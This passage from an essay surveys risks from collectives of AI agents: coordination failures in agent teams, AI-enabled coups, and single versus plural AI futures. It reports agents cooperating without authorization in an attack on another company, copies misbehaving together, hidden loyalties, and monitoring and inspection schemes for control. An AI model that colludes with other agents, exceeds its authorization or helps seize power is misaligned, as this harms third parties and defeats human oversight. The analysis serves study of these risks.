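All the agents in the sepsis task had the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent its own user. They built 77 scenarios in which users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and compared the teams of agents with a single coordinator that served every user.

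The teams did worse in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, a coordinator based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team whose agents could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%. Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

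In another setting, agents handled group bookings and food orders, and one user had a special request. That user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the ordering agent read it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Many of these orders came out right on a second try when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

Simple instructions also helped a lot. In the clinic setting, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the routine patients they displaced. Teams based on Opus 5 succeeded in about 70% of cases, and their coordinator succeeded in 84%. After the researchers told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere and to finish each booking before ending the call, the teams succeeded in 95% of cases.

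Hanson's doubts about coordination fit these results, but poor coordination is weak protection against a takeover. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it, and Paliskara and colleagues found that some fixes were easy. The agents also served different users, a source of conflict that copies with a shared aim wouldn't have.

Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that in July 2026, separately run OpenAI agents cooperated in an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, another AI company.

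Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that copies could become dangerous together without a secret long-term plan. If something in a situation makes one copy misbehave, it will probably affect other copies in the same situation. Many could then misbehave at once, even though earlier tests had found no hidden goal. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from another model family. He also warns that training agents to work well in teams may make them more willing to cooperate without authorization.

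### A few people in command

An obedient collective can also be dangerous if the people it obeys want to seize power. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models.

Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse orders or, as *Liberty by Design* points out, alert the public. A fully automated army or ministry would have no such people.

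Using AI copies in place of people could make a plot much easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 10,000 people, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it. The probability that it stays secret is about 1 in 22,000. If five people and an obedient collective can do the same work, that probability rises to 99.5%.

Developers could restore some of this protection by training models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. The models would have to refuse the developer's own managers too, and outsiders would need a way to check that nobody had removed this behavior. Refusing would also give the model a small part in deciding which government is legitimate. During a disputed election, each side might accuse the other of attempting a coup, and every copy would probably reach the same verdict. A human army might split instead, which is dangerous but makes it harder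 for one person to command everyone.

Shulman thought a superorganism made up of billions of copies of one trusted emulation could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force whose loyalty never changed. He thought these institutions could protect a democratic constitution or keep a dictatorship in power permanently.

### One collective or many

Some people hope to prevent such a concentration of power by having many AIs. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made this case in October 2026 in the podcast episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future* (Parekh, 2026) quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to a single one with an IQ of a trillion. Altman argues that society is robust because many people cooperate and keep each other in check, and he hopes that many AIs could do the same.

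In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from history. He contrasts a "Singleton" world, in which the most trustworthy developers build one supreme AI, with a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful models. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, but points out that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He thinks that the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments, and that people who want a single AI must therefore provide extremely strong evidence.

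One of Naam's readers, Rod Deyo, replied that variety isn't automatically good, and gave the example of a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is fair for abilities that help attackers more than defenders. If one group in a thousand uses its AI to start an epidemic, the other 999 may not be able to stop it, even if they all have good intentions.

The number of AIs is also a poor measure of how widely power is spread. If there were a trillion AIs, about 125 for every person alive, but three companies owned them all, those companies would have most of the power. Having different owners may not be enough to spread power either. Amodei notes that developers use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that most systems may come from a handful of base models. Karnofsky adds that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people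 if the AIs had more in common with each other than with humans.

Even AIs that never cooperate could leave people without power. Naam's plural societies succeeded when governments and companies needed people's work, but competing collectives might not need it. This could lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Shulman worries that competition could also change the AIs' values. If a change made emulations more productive but risked altering their values, any group that rejected it might lose its hardware to one that accepted it. After many such changes, the winners might value nothing that people care about.

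A single collective avoids that competition, but the outcome then depends on who controls it and whether it works as intended. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees that the industry had discussed three proposals for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that its rivals need.

Altman no longer seems to think that having many AIs would be enough. On a podcast released on December 6, he called for limits on how far AI may get ahead of people, as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He argued that "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control." Such limits would need an agreement covering every major developer.

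Shulman's paper proposes one way to enforce such an agreement. Rival powers could form joint inspection teams from copies that each of them trusts. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and would return to their saved state after each inspection, so they couldn't carry secrets home. This might let several collectives restrain each other without merging into one. But the agreement would protect the powers that supplied the inspectors, and people with no say in any of those powers would still depend on their goodwill.
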